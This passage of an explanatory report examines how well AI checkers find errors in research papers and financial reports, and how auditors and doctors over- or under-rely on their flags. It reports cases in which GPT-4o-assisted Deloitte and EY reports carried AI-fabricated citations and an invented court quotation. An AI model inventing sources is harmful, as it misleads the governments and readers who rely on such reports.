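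Longer documents are a better explanation for at least part of the rise. In 2024–2025, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more text to search. But the count still rose when the researchers ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

Recent NeurIPS papers therefore probably do contain more errors, but their authors aren't necessarily more careless, because ten pages from 2025 may contain more formulas and tables than ten pages from 2021. A count of errors per formula or per table could settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

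### Errors that authors have admitted

Another way to test a checker is to give it papers whose authors have already acknowledged a mistake. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* with SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 such errors. The errors come from papers withdrawn from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. Mistakes in equations and proofs account for 37 of the errors and duplicated images for 27. Only 18 are mismatched data and 4 are misreported statistics.

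The best model in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors with a precision of 6.1 percent. This precision is not comparable to the 83 percent in Bianchi's study, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that did not match one of the 91 errors as false, although they allowed that a model could in principle find others. Their figures imply that o3 raised about 315 flags, so its precision would have been only 29 percent even if those flags had included all 91 errors.

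Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, mostly in mathematics and physics. Each model could list up to five problems per paper. For 48.2 percent of the papers, o3 listed the problem that the authors had given. Two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judges, and both had to agree on a match. With Gemini as the only judge, o3 would have scored 80.4 percent. The judges also estimated that 29.5 percent of o3's flags were real errors, but no human expert checked them.

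Newer models do better, at least on mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 100 mathematics papers that their authors had later corrected on arXiv. GPT-5.4 mini found about 60 percent of the known errors, but only after eight runs on each paper. It also flagged several other possible errors per paper. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors hadn't mentioned, so the number of extra flags is only an upper limit on false alarms.

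*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes PAT, the Google system with the highest score. PAT divides a paper into parts by theme, spends more computing time on the harder parts, and combines the findings into one report. It found 89.7 percent of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT uses, found 55.2 percent.

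| Errors tested | Checker | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 91 errors of all types (SPOT) | o3 | 21.1% |
| Errors in 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 48.2% |
| Errors in 100 corrected mathematics papers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% |
| 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55.2% |
| The same 29 errors | PAT | 89.7% |

Google's paper compares its results with o3's 21.1 percent, which makes progress look faster than it was. That score covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had found 62.6 percent within four attempts. Google also used a more lenient grader. PAT's last step includes a web search, which could in principle turn up a retraction notice. For this reason, Zhang and Abernethy did not give their models a search tool.

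Jayaram and colleagues don't report PAT's precision on these papers, but they explain why it matters. If a model raises ten flags per run and has a 10 percent chance of finding the critical error each time, ten runs would leave someone with about 100 flags to read for one important error. PAT is designed to avoid this by coordinating its searches and removing duplicates.

The newest results also say little about numbers in tables, because Google left out SPOT's data inconsistencies and statistical errors.

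### Flaws that researchers planted

Planted flaws allow larger tests, but the results depend on what the researchers ask the model to do. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) asked 12 automatic reviewers for ordinary peer reviews. They took 133 papers and had a language model break the link between results and conclusions, for example by lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. They also made harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling. None of the reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless changes.

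Those reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The study also measured the reviews' tone, scores and number of comments on soundness, not whether they mentioned the planted flaw. A reviewer that noticed a few flaws might not have shifted these averages enough to show. The result is a good reason not to treat a favourable AI review as evidence that a paper's reasoning is sound, but it is weaker evidence about how well models find errors when asked to look for them.

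In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find errors in 713 test cases, each containing a flaw that undermines one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5 did best, including the flawed passage among its ten suggestions 39.1 percent of the time and among its top three 19.2 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the flaws, and the scores are low partly because the researchers discarded any flaw that the model that wrote it could find. Only 7 percent of the 9,154 flaws that GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters.

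More recent tests with GPT-5.5 produced higher scores. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. The models had found nearly every error in the first version of the test, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important information from the papers. All the systems missed the same seven errors, which were all deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it had reported all its measures. A check for contradictions would not reveal this omission, because the remaining text is consistent.

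GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not check how many of the others were right.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found almost the same recall, 71.6 percent, when GPT-5.5 checked papers one passage at a time using their OpenAIReview software. But the model found only 47.3 percent of the small changes planted in formulas and numbers, compared with 83.3 percent of the planted false claims. Some of the small changes may not have been real errors. When the researchers examined 40 planted errors by hand, they judged 7 to be invalid or ambiguous, and these were concentrated in two types of error, one of which was changed numbers.

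Small errors can also be harder to find because they matter less to the argument. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into AI papers and mapped how each altered statement related to the paper's main claims. Review systems found fewer of the contradictions that were further from a main claim.

### Numbers, code and false alarms

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent results on numerical errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. About 45 of the errors in each field were numerical, such as two swapped digits or percentages that add up to more than 100. In the table below, the short request was one sentence asking for a referee's report, while the detailed request was 978 lines long and told the model what to check. Claude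 Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, used Claude Opus 4.7 in these tests.

| Checker and request | Numerical errors found, astrophysics | Numerical errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code, short | 42.2% | 42.2% |
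| Claude Code, detailed | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 79.5% | 91.1% |

The ability to run code helped only when the instructions led Claude to use it. Claude Code wrote its reports on the astrophysics papers without running any calculations when given the short request, but wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the detailed one. An office that lets a model run code but gives it no list of checks may therefore gain nothing.

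Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the checkers on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the flags were clearly false. This is a share of flags, not a false positive rate. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of the mathematics flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine learning papers. The researchers used part of their own reviewer, Skepthical, to judge those flags, which may have favoured it in the comparison.

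Simply asking a model whether a paper contains errors is much less useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models this question about articles from eight journals. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost all. Some of those answers may have been right, given how many errors Bianchi's team confirmed, but an editor couldn't use them to decide which papers to examine first.

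### Checkers in use

The Black Spatula Project, which is open to volunteers, is named after a 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The authors multiplied a safe daily dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. The mistake made the estimated exposure look like more than 80 percent of the limit, when it was about 8 percent. The authors corrected the number but said that it did not affect their conclusion. The project aims to find such errors with AI, and it inspired Zhang and Abernethy's study. YesNoError, a similar effort, is tied to a cryptocurrency. The accuracy of such projects depends on how many of their flags turn out to be right, not on how many papers they scan.

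Conferences have offered authors checks before submission. Google provided PAT to authors at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, in November 2025 and at ICML, a machine learning conference, in January 2026. PAT used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In follow-up surveys, 12 percent of STOC respondents and 35 percent of ICML respondents said it had found a significant gap in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix.

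Over 90 percent of respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56 percent at STOC and 65 percent at ICML considered it mostly or entirely factual. The 857 responses cover at most 18 percent of the submissions, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond.

Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add assessments by Refine.ink, a commercial checker, to their journals' submission process. In his test, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 for 30 cents. But Refine.ink found more errors that every other system missed.

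Individual researchers can also use AI to check papers in their own field. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof in his own 2023 paper, which a co-author had already noticed. Some of the others involved counterexamples to published theorems.

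All five of the AI's flags were correct, which is encouraging, but a checker with a precision of only 55 percent would get five out of five about one time in 20. The account also can't show how many errors the AI missed, as Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges. It missed about three if it finds 60 percent of errors of this kind, and about 20 if it finds 20 percent.

### What happens after a flag

Before publication, a paper's author decides how to respond to the model's comments. Nguyen and colleagues studied 1,360 reviews that their public website produced with Claude Opus 4.6. Users saw 27,587 comments and marked 1,348 (4.9 percent) as resolved. They resolved 41 percent of the comments they had voted against but only 24 percent of those they had voted for, so many were probably marking comments as resolved to dismiss them, not because they had fixed an error.

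Users voted against 283 comments. A language model sorted these by likely reason, classing 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial, and 63 as correct but dismissed by the author.

Correcting a published paper usually requires the authors or the journal to act. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that many known mistakes are never documented in writing, though this is one mathematician's view. There is no reliable figure for the share of AI flags that lead to a correction. SPOT can't be used to estimate it, because Son and colleagues included only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 errors but don't say whether anyone corrected them, and they paraphrase their examples instead of quoting the papers.

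Authors can post new versions of their papers on arXiv themselves, and the notes they attach show that confirmed errors affect results to different degrees. One author corrected a lemma after a reader pointed out a mistake in the calculations, and the main results still held. Another reported that a lemma's proof was wrong and that nobody knew whether the main result was true. Castillo-Ramirez suggests linking each paper to a public record of reported mistakes that shows whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

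Such a record would also need a way to handle false accusations. In 2016, statcheck reports on about 50,000 psychology papers appeared on PubPeer, and the German Psychological Society objected that wrong flags could harm researchers' reputations. Nobody has a good estimate of that harm. But at the precision Bianchi's team measured, publishing every flag on their 2,500 papers without review would have produced nearly 2,000 false accusations.

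Reviewing the flags first also takes a lot of time. Castillo-Ramirez could verify a concrete counterexample in minutes, but the checker raised about 11,650 flags across the 2,500 papers. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about a year, while running the checker cost less than $1,250.

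## How auditors and reviewers act on AI results

Few offices can spare someone for a year to read an AI checker's flags, so the people who receive them take shortcuts. Some accept a flag without checking it, and some assume that a document without flags is clean. Others stop reading flags because so many are wrong. The number of errors people correct depends on both these habits and the checker.

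### Wrong flags and false reassurance

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output, or the absence of a warning from it, without the necessary checks. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, describes two kinds of mistake it causes.

In an error of commission, a person accepts something wrong that the AI produced. GPT-4.1 flagged Cisco's current assets as not adding up, but the shortened statement had left some of them out. An auditor who passed that flag on to Cisco as a finding would have made this error. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem that the AI missed. A reviewer would make this error by signing off on the school district's table because a checker raised no flag, and the clerk's 1,456 would go into print.

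The absence of a flag is some evidence that a statement is correct, but its strength depends on how many errors the checker finds. In the earlier example of 1,000 financial statements with 30 errors, a checker with 79 percent recall left about 6 errors among some 900 unflagged statements, which reduced the chance that an unflagged statement was wrong from 3 percent to 0.7 percent. If the checker had found only 7 percent of the errors, as GPT-5 did with the errors that analysts had noticed in real reports, the chance would still be about 3 percent, and the reader would have learned almost nothing. The reader can't distinguish these cases from the absence of flags alone.

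### When people stop reading the flags

The opposite failure is disuse, in which people ignore a tool that could have helped them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews human-factors research and reports that false alarms often cause disuse. Hospital staff call this problem alarm fatigue.

Suppose the checker in the example also flags 8.2 percent of the clean statements, so only 24 of its roughly 103 flags are right. The table shows what four imaginary reviewers would achieve with these flags, assuming that anyone who checks a flag reaches the right answer.

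| What the reviewer does | Errors corrected, out of 30 | Sound statements wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 24 | About 80 |
| Checks every flag | 24 | 0 |
| Checks half the flags and ignores the rest | 12 | 0 |
| Checks every flag, then rereads the unflagged statements and notices half the errors in them | 27 | 0 |

The reviewer who ignores half the flags corrects fewer errors than one who relies on Panda's 15 fixed rules, which would find 16 of the 30 errors with no false alarms. So a checker with lower recall can be the better choice if people trust its flags enough to read them all. The reviewer in the last row corrects the most errors but has to reread about 900 statements to find three more.

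Real reviewers also misjudge flags they do read. The financial experts in the FIND research often disagreed about whether a flag was right, and some authors on the OpenAIReview website voted against comments that were probably correct. False alarms may not explain those votes, though, because authors have their own reasons to reject criticism.

### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Experiments with auditors have mostly measured how much they rely on AI, not whether relying on it makes them right. Medicine has clearer evidence. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade from an AI system, and the researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gives the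 results for two groups.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between correct and incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

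The results may not carry over to simple sums, because an auditor who doubts a flag about five enrolment figures can add them up in half a minute, while a radiologist has no similar way to check a grade. Flags that call for judgement are more like mammograms. For example, whether a company should have recorded a warrant as a liability depends on how someone reads the warrant's terms, and a junior auditor might well defer to a confident explanation from the AI.

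Another medical trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. Eight pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI system, in two rounds four weeks apart. Accuracy fell with AI help in 32 observations, or 0.6 percent. In 12 of them, the pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

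The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.6 percent is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right. The radiologists' scores of 19.8 and 45.5 percent cover only cases where the AI's advice was wrong. If an AI system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and people follow it in half of those, they follow wrong advice in only 1 percent of all cases. An office needs both kinds of figure, and can use them if it knows how often its checker is wrong.

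Some of the harm comes from the bad advice itself, whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Still, in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, experts' beliefs about who wrote a scientific text significantly changed how many edits they made.

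The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A form that lets reviewers accept a flag with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would probably make them less likely to reject wrong flags.

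### Why missed errors are harder to study

Most of these experiments test errors of commission, because researchers can easily show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Incorrect advice was followed by 9.0 percent of one sample and 3.9 percent of the other. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always saw a suggestion before they could correct anything.

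The closest evidence on how people respond when an AI gives no result comes from clinicians using a system that withheld some of its predictions. When the AI was accurate, clinicians chose the right treatment 76 percent of the time alone and 81 percent of the time with its predictions. Withholding predictions that were likely to be wrong reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, according to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

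An auditor who sees no flags will probably be more reassured than those clinicians were, because the system appears to have found nothing rather than declined to answer. The finding matters for tools such as FinVerify and VeriFin, which abstain when they lack the data to check a number. If the report lists only rejected figures, a reader can't tell which of the others passed and which were never checked. Listing the unchecked figures separately would take little effort.

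### Explanations and deciding first

Many checkers explain each flag, but explanations can increase overreliance on AI, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, "The rows add up to 5,208 but the printed total is 5,155" is useful because the reader can check it by adding the rows. A paragraph on why a liability belongs in another category may sound convincing without helping the reader check the flag.

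The form of the AI's help can also affect people's decisions. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people on choosing which legal provision applied to illegal online content. Some received a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. Others received "evaluative" help, which generally sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times higher with evaluative help (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 28).

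If 20 percent of people had chosen correctly with conventional explanations, the odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives 11 to 4, or a probability of about 73 percent. Near the bottom of the interval, the probability would be about 52 percent, which is still a large effect. However, the comparison is with another kind of AI help, not with people working alone.

In the same experiment, people coped much better when the AI's suggestion was clearly off the subject than when it was nearly right. False flags about a company's accounts are often nearly right. For example, GPT-4.1's arithmetic on Cisco's assets was correct, but its conclusion was wrong. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have confirmed the flag.

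Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, also reduces overreliance. This suits a radiologist, who would look at the image anyway. But an auditor would have to read the report before opening the list of flags, and checking the tables in one financial report takes about four hours.

A compromise is to read a random sample of documents first. For 1,000 reports, a 5 percent sample would take one person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The errors this person found that the checker missed would also let the office estimate the checker's recall on the office's own documents, which it can't do from the flags alone.

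### Auditors who hold back and clients who don't

Some auditors rely on AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two experiments on how auditors use AI-supported advice from specialists. In the first, the researchers had some auditors write about their strongest professional skills beforehand, to see whether this would make them more open to the advice. The researchers had expected highly experienced auditors to distrust the algorithm or its hidden workings, but in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), they attribute the resistance to a threat to professional identity.

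If they are right, an accuracy score may not persuade an experienced auditor to read the flags. But making auditors more willing to use advice helps only if the advice is good. An auditor with the list of 103 flags, 80 of them wrong, has sound reasons for caution unrelated to identity.

The auditor's client may be less sceptical of AI evidence. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system rather than a person. On a real patent, the difference would have been $1,045,391.

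Companies normally contest audit adjustments, which helps expose auditors' mistakes. A manager who finds AI evidence more reasonable may argue less, even when that evidence is wrong. Both sides could then miss an auditor's error of commission.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments that would come closer to measuring accuracy. They predict that auditors who automate work with generative AI will have less intrinsic motivation and worse judgement. The second experiment would test this on a later audit task. If the prediction holds, automation could harm work done without the AI, and comparing flags with errors would not reveal that harm.

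### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte that cited nonexistent works. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references, which included a book attributed to a law professor at his university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

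Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 that removed the false material and disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, which Leodex's *KPMG* describes as a refund of portions of the contract. The $290,000 in the title of Germer's *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (2026) is close to the full contract price in US dollars, not the amount refunded.

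Deloitte's team used AI to help produce a report, not to check one, and the known errors were in references rather than numbers. But like the clerk's 1,456, an invented reference contradicts nothing else in the document, so a search for inconsistencies would have missed it. Someone had to look up the works, and neither Deloitte nor the department did so before publication. An outsider who knew the field well enough to be suspicious looked them up.

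In a similar case, EY withdrew a cybersecurity report in May 2026. According to Leodex, AI had fabricated 16 of the report's 27 citations. Checking three citations at random would have had about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

### The executives who trust AI

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (August 2026) reported that 84 percent of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. In the same survey, 26 percent said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the organisation. Workiva sponsored the survey and sells software for producing and tracing company reports, so it benefits if executives worry about untraceable AI output.

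Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits the 84 percent into 45 percent who were very confident and 39 percent who were somewhat confident, and says the question was about AI outputs in an annual report. It calls this "likely a false confidence". But an executive who knows of one AI error among thousands of correct figures might reasonably remain somewhat confident. At least 10 percent of respondents must have been confident despite having seen an error, since the 84 percent who were confident and the 26 percent who had seen an error add up to 110, but the survey doesn't show how many of the very confident had seen one.

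The 26 percent is a share of respondents, not an error rate. It leaves out errors that internal auditors never found, and it doesn't separate a wrong total from a badly worded sentence. Of the 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals Workiva polled, 847 were top executives, so "executives" in its announcement may cover many people in less senior jobs.

Other surveys seem to show the opposite attitude. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a survey by Datarails, another software company, in which a vast majority of chief financial officers did not trust AI to produce board-ready material. ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, commissioned research in which 72 percent of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or make wrong decisions.

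These answers are more consistent with each other than the headlines are. A finance chief can think that AI output is usually accurate, fear that it is sometimes wrong, and refuse to send it to the board unread. Survey answers are also a poor guide to whether people check the fortieth flag on a list.

### What audit rules require

Professional rules hold the auditor responsible, whatever the software's results. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to examine large sets of electronic data. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most American companies the 2026 accounts are the first affected.

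If an auditor uses software to pick out every journal entry above $1 million posted on a weekend, the amended standards require the auditor to investigate those entries and determine whether they point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. It is not enough to copy the list into the audit file, or to dismiss it because last year's list was full of false alarms.

Under an existing rule, auditors who test entries that software picked out for particular characteristics may not project the results to the other entries. If the software picks out weekend entries and all of them turn out to be sound, the auditor still can't conclude that the weekday entries are sound too.

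Regulators have warned about overreliance on technology for some time. *Overreliance on automation*, by the English accountancy body ICAEW, reports that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries use, cautioned in 2021 that new technology could lead to automation bias. It adds that auditors may move from analysing data to passively evaluating an AI's analysis, and so lose their grasp of the wider context. In December 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair warned that overreliance on AI threatens professional scepticism, according to Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real*.

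The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance adds no new requirements, and uses an example of an AI tool to show how a firm might apply existing standards and what it should document. The council also reviewed how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools. It found that the firms could tell how often their staff used the tools, but did not formally monitor their effect on audit quality.

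Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey in which half of the finance leaders said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. But clients see little of an auditor's work and can't count the errors the auditor missed.

A firm could measure part of the effect with what Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call a reliance drill, an exercise that tests whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. For document checking, a drill could work like this:

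1. Someone takes a report whose errors the firm already knows and runs the checker on it.
2. They add several false flags to the list and delete several true ones.
3. A reviewer who doesn't know about the changes works through the report as usual.
4. The firm counts the false flags that the reviewer accepted, the true flags that the reviewer dismissed, and the deleted errors that the reviewer found anyway.

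The last count would measure errors of omission, which most experiments leave out. The drill should use a report that has already been published, so that a planted mistake can't end up in the official version. Reviewers who expect a drill may be more careful than usual.

Some public auditors limit how they use AI flags. Wuryantiningsih, of Indonesia's state audit board, describes a system called AIDA that looks for unusual patterns at state-owned companies, such as clusters of cancelled tickets or loans that a bank keeps restructuring. AIDA identifies risks but does not generate findings. That rule guards against errors of commission, since auditors need further evidence before they can report a pattern as a finding. It offers less protection against missed problems at companies where AIDA detects nothing unusual.

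### The Dutch energy audit

*Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit published in January 2026 for which the Netherlands Court of Audit relied heavily on AI. Dutch law obliges larger energy users to take any energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also subsidises such measures, and the auditors wanted to know whether it was paying businesses to do what the law already required. AI helped them analyse the data and map where the subsidies overlapped with the obligation.

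The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) examined 17 schemes. Four definitely overlapped with the obligation, and four more might have. The court put the 2023 overlap at no more than €51.4 million, just under 5 percent of that year's spending on the schemes.

The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?*, describes how people arrived at these figures. The auditors first interviewed the ministries and agencies responsible for each scheme. They then compared each year's subsidised measures with the official list of obligatory ones, using the 2019 list up to June 2023 and the 2023 list after that. The maximum was the total money for matching measures, and the minimum counted only money that went to businesses known to be under the obligation.

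The report also explains why each estimate could be wrong. For example, a grant for sports clubs covers insulation, which is obligatory for cavity walls but not for floors, and the grant records don't show which a club chose. The auditors counted all the insulation in the maximum, which may therefore be too high.

The minimum estimate of overlapping subsidies, €9.6 million in 2023, could be too low or too high. Only 44 percent of the businesses that had to report to the government that year did so, and the auditors could identify only those. If the others had received overlapping subsidies at the same rate, the figure would be about €22 million. But some businesses had exemptions from particular measures, and the auditors couldn't see which, so part of the €9.6 million may not be overlap.

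This record lets readers challenge the estimates, but the method appendix doesn't mention AI, so they can't tell which matches a model proposed, how many of those an auditor checked, or how many the auditor rejected. That information would have shown how precise the model was on real documents.

A checker might also flag some numbers in the court's English summary. According to the summary, 11 schemes prevented overlap and 8 had or may have had it. These add up to 19 schemes instead of 17, which is not an error because some of the 11 prevented overlap only in part and so belong in both groups. The summary also gives the threshold for the obligation as 25,000 "m2" of gas, which is a unit of area, while Ligthart and colleagues give it in cubic metres.

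The listed costs of the 17 schemes in 2024 add up to about €1,417 million, but the summary's table of yearly totals shows €1,226 million. The difference of about €190 million is close to the €189 million listed for one sports scheme, so the total may leave that scheme out. Anyone can check the sums, but only the court could say whether the difference is a mistake or a choice about what to count.

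## AI checkers as scalable oversight and the errors they share

Few readers of the Dutch court's summary would add up the costs of 17 schemes without a reason, but anyone told that the total looks €190 million too low can confirm the gap in a few minutes. The case for AI checking as scalable oversight is that finding an error takes more effort than confirming it, so a model can do the searching and a person can judge what it finds.

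An auditor who spends four hours checking the tables in each report would cover ten reports in a 40-hour week. If a model searches the tables instead and raises 3.2 flags per report, as GPT-5 did on FIND, and the auditor judges each flag in five minutes, the same week would cover 150 reports. The gain disappears if flags take much longer to judge, and the auditor would catch only the errors that the model flags.

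### People and models together

Early tests were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult questions did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

OpenAI tried a similar idea on computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), it paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model called CriticGPT to point them out. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as the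 model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

The reviewers often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they improved its precision but did little for its recall. One would expect this of people who start from a list of flags.

Help with searching can be valuable even to people who already have other tools. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), eight experienced editors looked for statements in Wikipedia articles that conflicted with the rest of the encyclopedia. Each spent half an hour on one article with a browser extension that highlighted possible conflicts, and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. The sample was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several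 inconsistencies, so the test didn't show how much time editors would waste on articles without any.

### Flags that are hard to confirm

An apparent conflict can disappear when someone reads the rest of the document. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicts in the rules that tell an AI model how to behave. Two simple methods gave a model the full text and together reported 25 conflicts, all of them false. The model often overlooked a nearby exception. For example, it reported a conflict between a permission to transform content and the rules on prohibited content, although the passage granting the permission explicitly covered that case. Another method, which gave the model linked rules instead of the full text, found 3 real conflicts but raised 221 flags.

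Tax laws contain many such exceptions. A reviewer who read only the two passages the model quoted would confirm the false conflict. To reject it, the reviewer has to search for the exception, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save. Financial accounts pose a similar problem, as with GPT-4.1's false alarm about Cisco's current assets. Even with the full documents, the experts in the FIND research often disagreed about GPT-5's flags.

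Outside data can settle some of these questions, but a missing record is hard to interpret. *HALLMARK* (2026) studied checkers that look up a paper's references in publication databases. Flagging a reference if any one database lacked it produced a false positive rate of 72.9 percent, while flagging only references missing from every database produced a rate of 4.9 percent on the same lookups. The second rule caught fewer fake references, but adding a check for details that contradicted a database record raised recall to 82 percent, with a false positive rate of 5.1 percent. Someone who compares a company's filing with outside records must also decide what a missing record means.

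### Errors that nobody flags

A person can't confirm an error that the model never reported. Lovering and colleagues ran several models on drafts of their own paper more than once, then found another inconsistency by hand. The columns of an appendix table were in the wrong order, so its figures clashed with the main results.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors left among documents that nobody reviews. If b is the base rate, r is recall and q is the share of documents that someone reviews, then:

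error rate among unreviewed documents = b(1 − r) / (1 − q)

With a base rate of 3 percent, recall of 79 percent and a review of the 10.3 percent of documents that the checker flagged, the result is 0.7 percent, as in the earlier example. An office can get only q from the list of flags and has to find b and r some other way.

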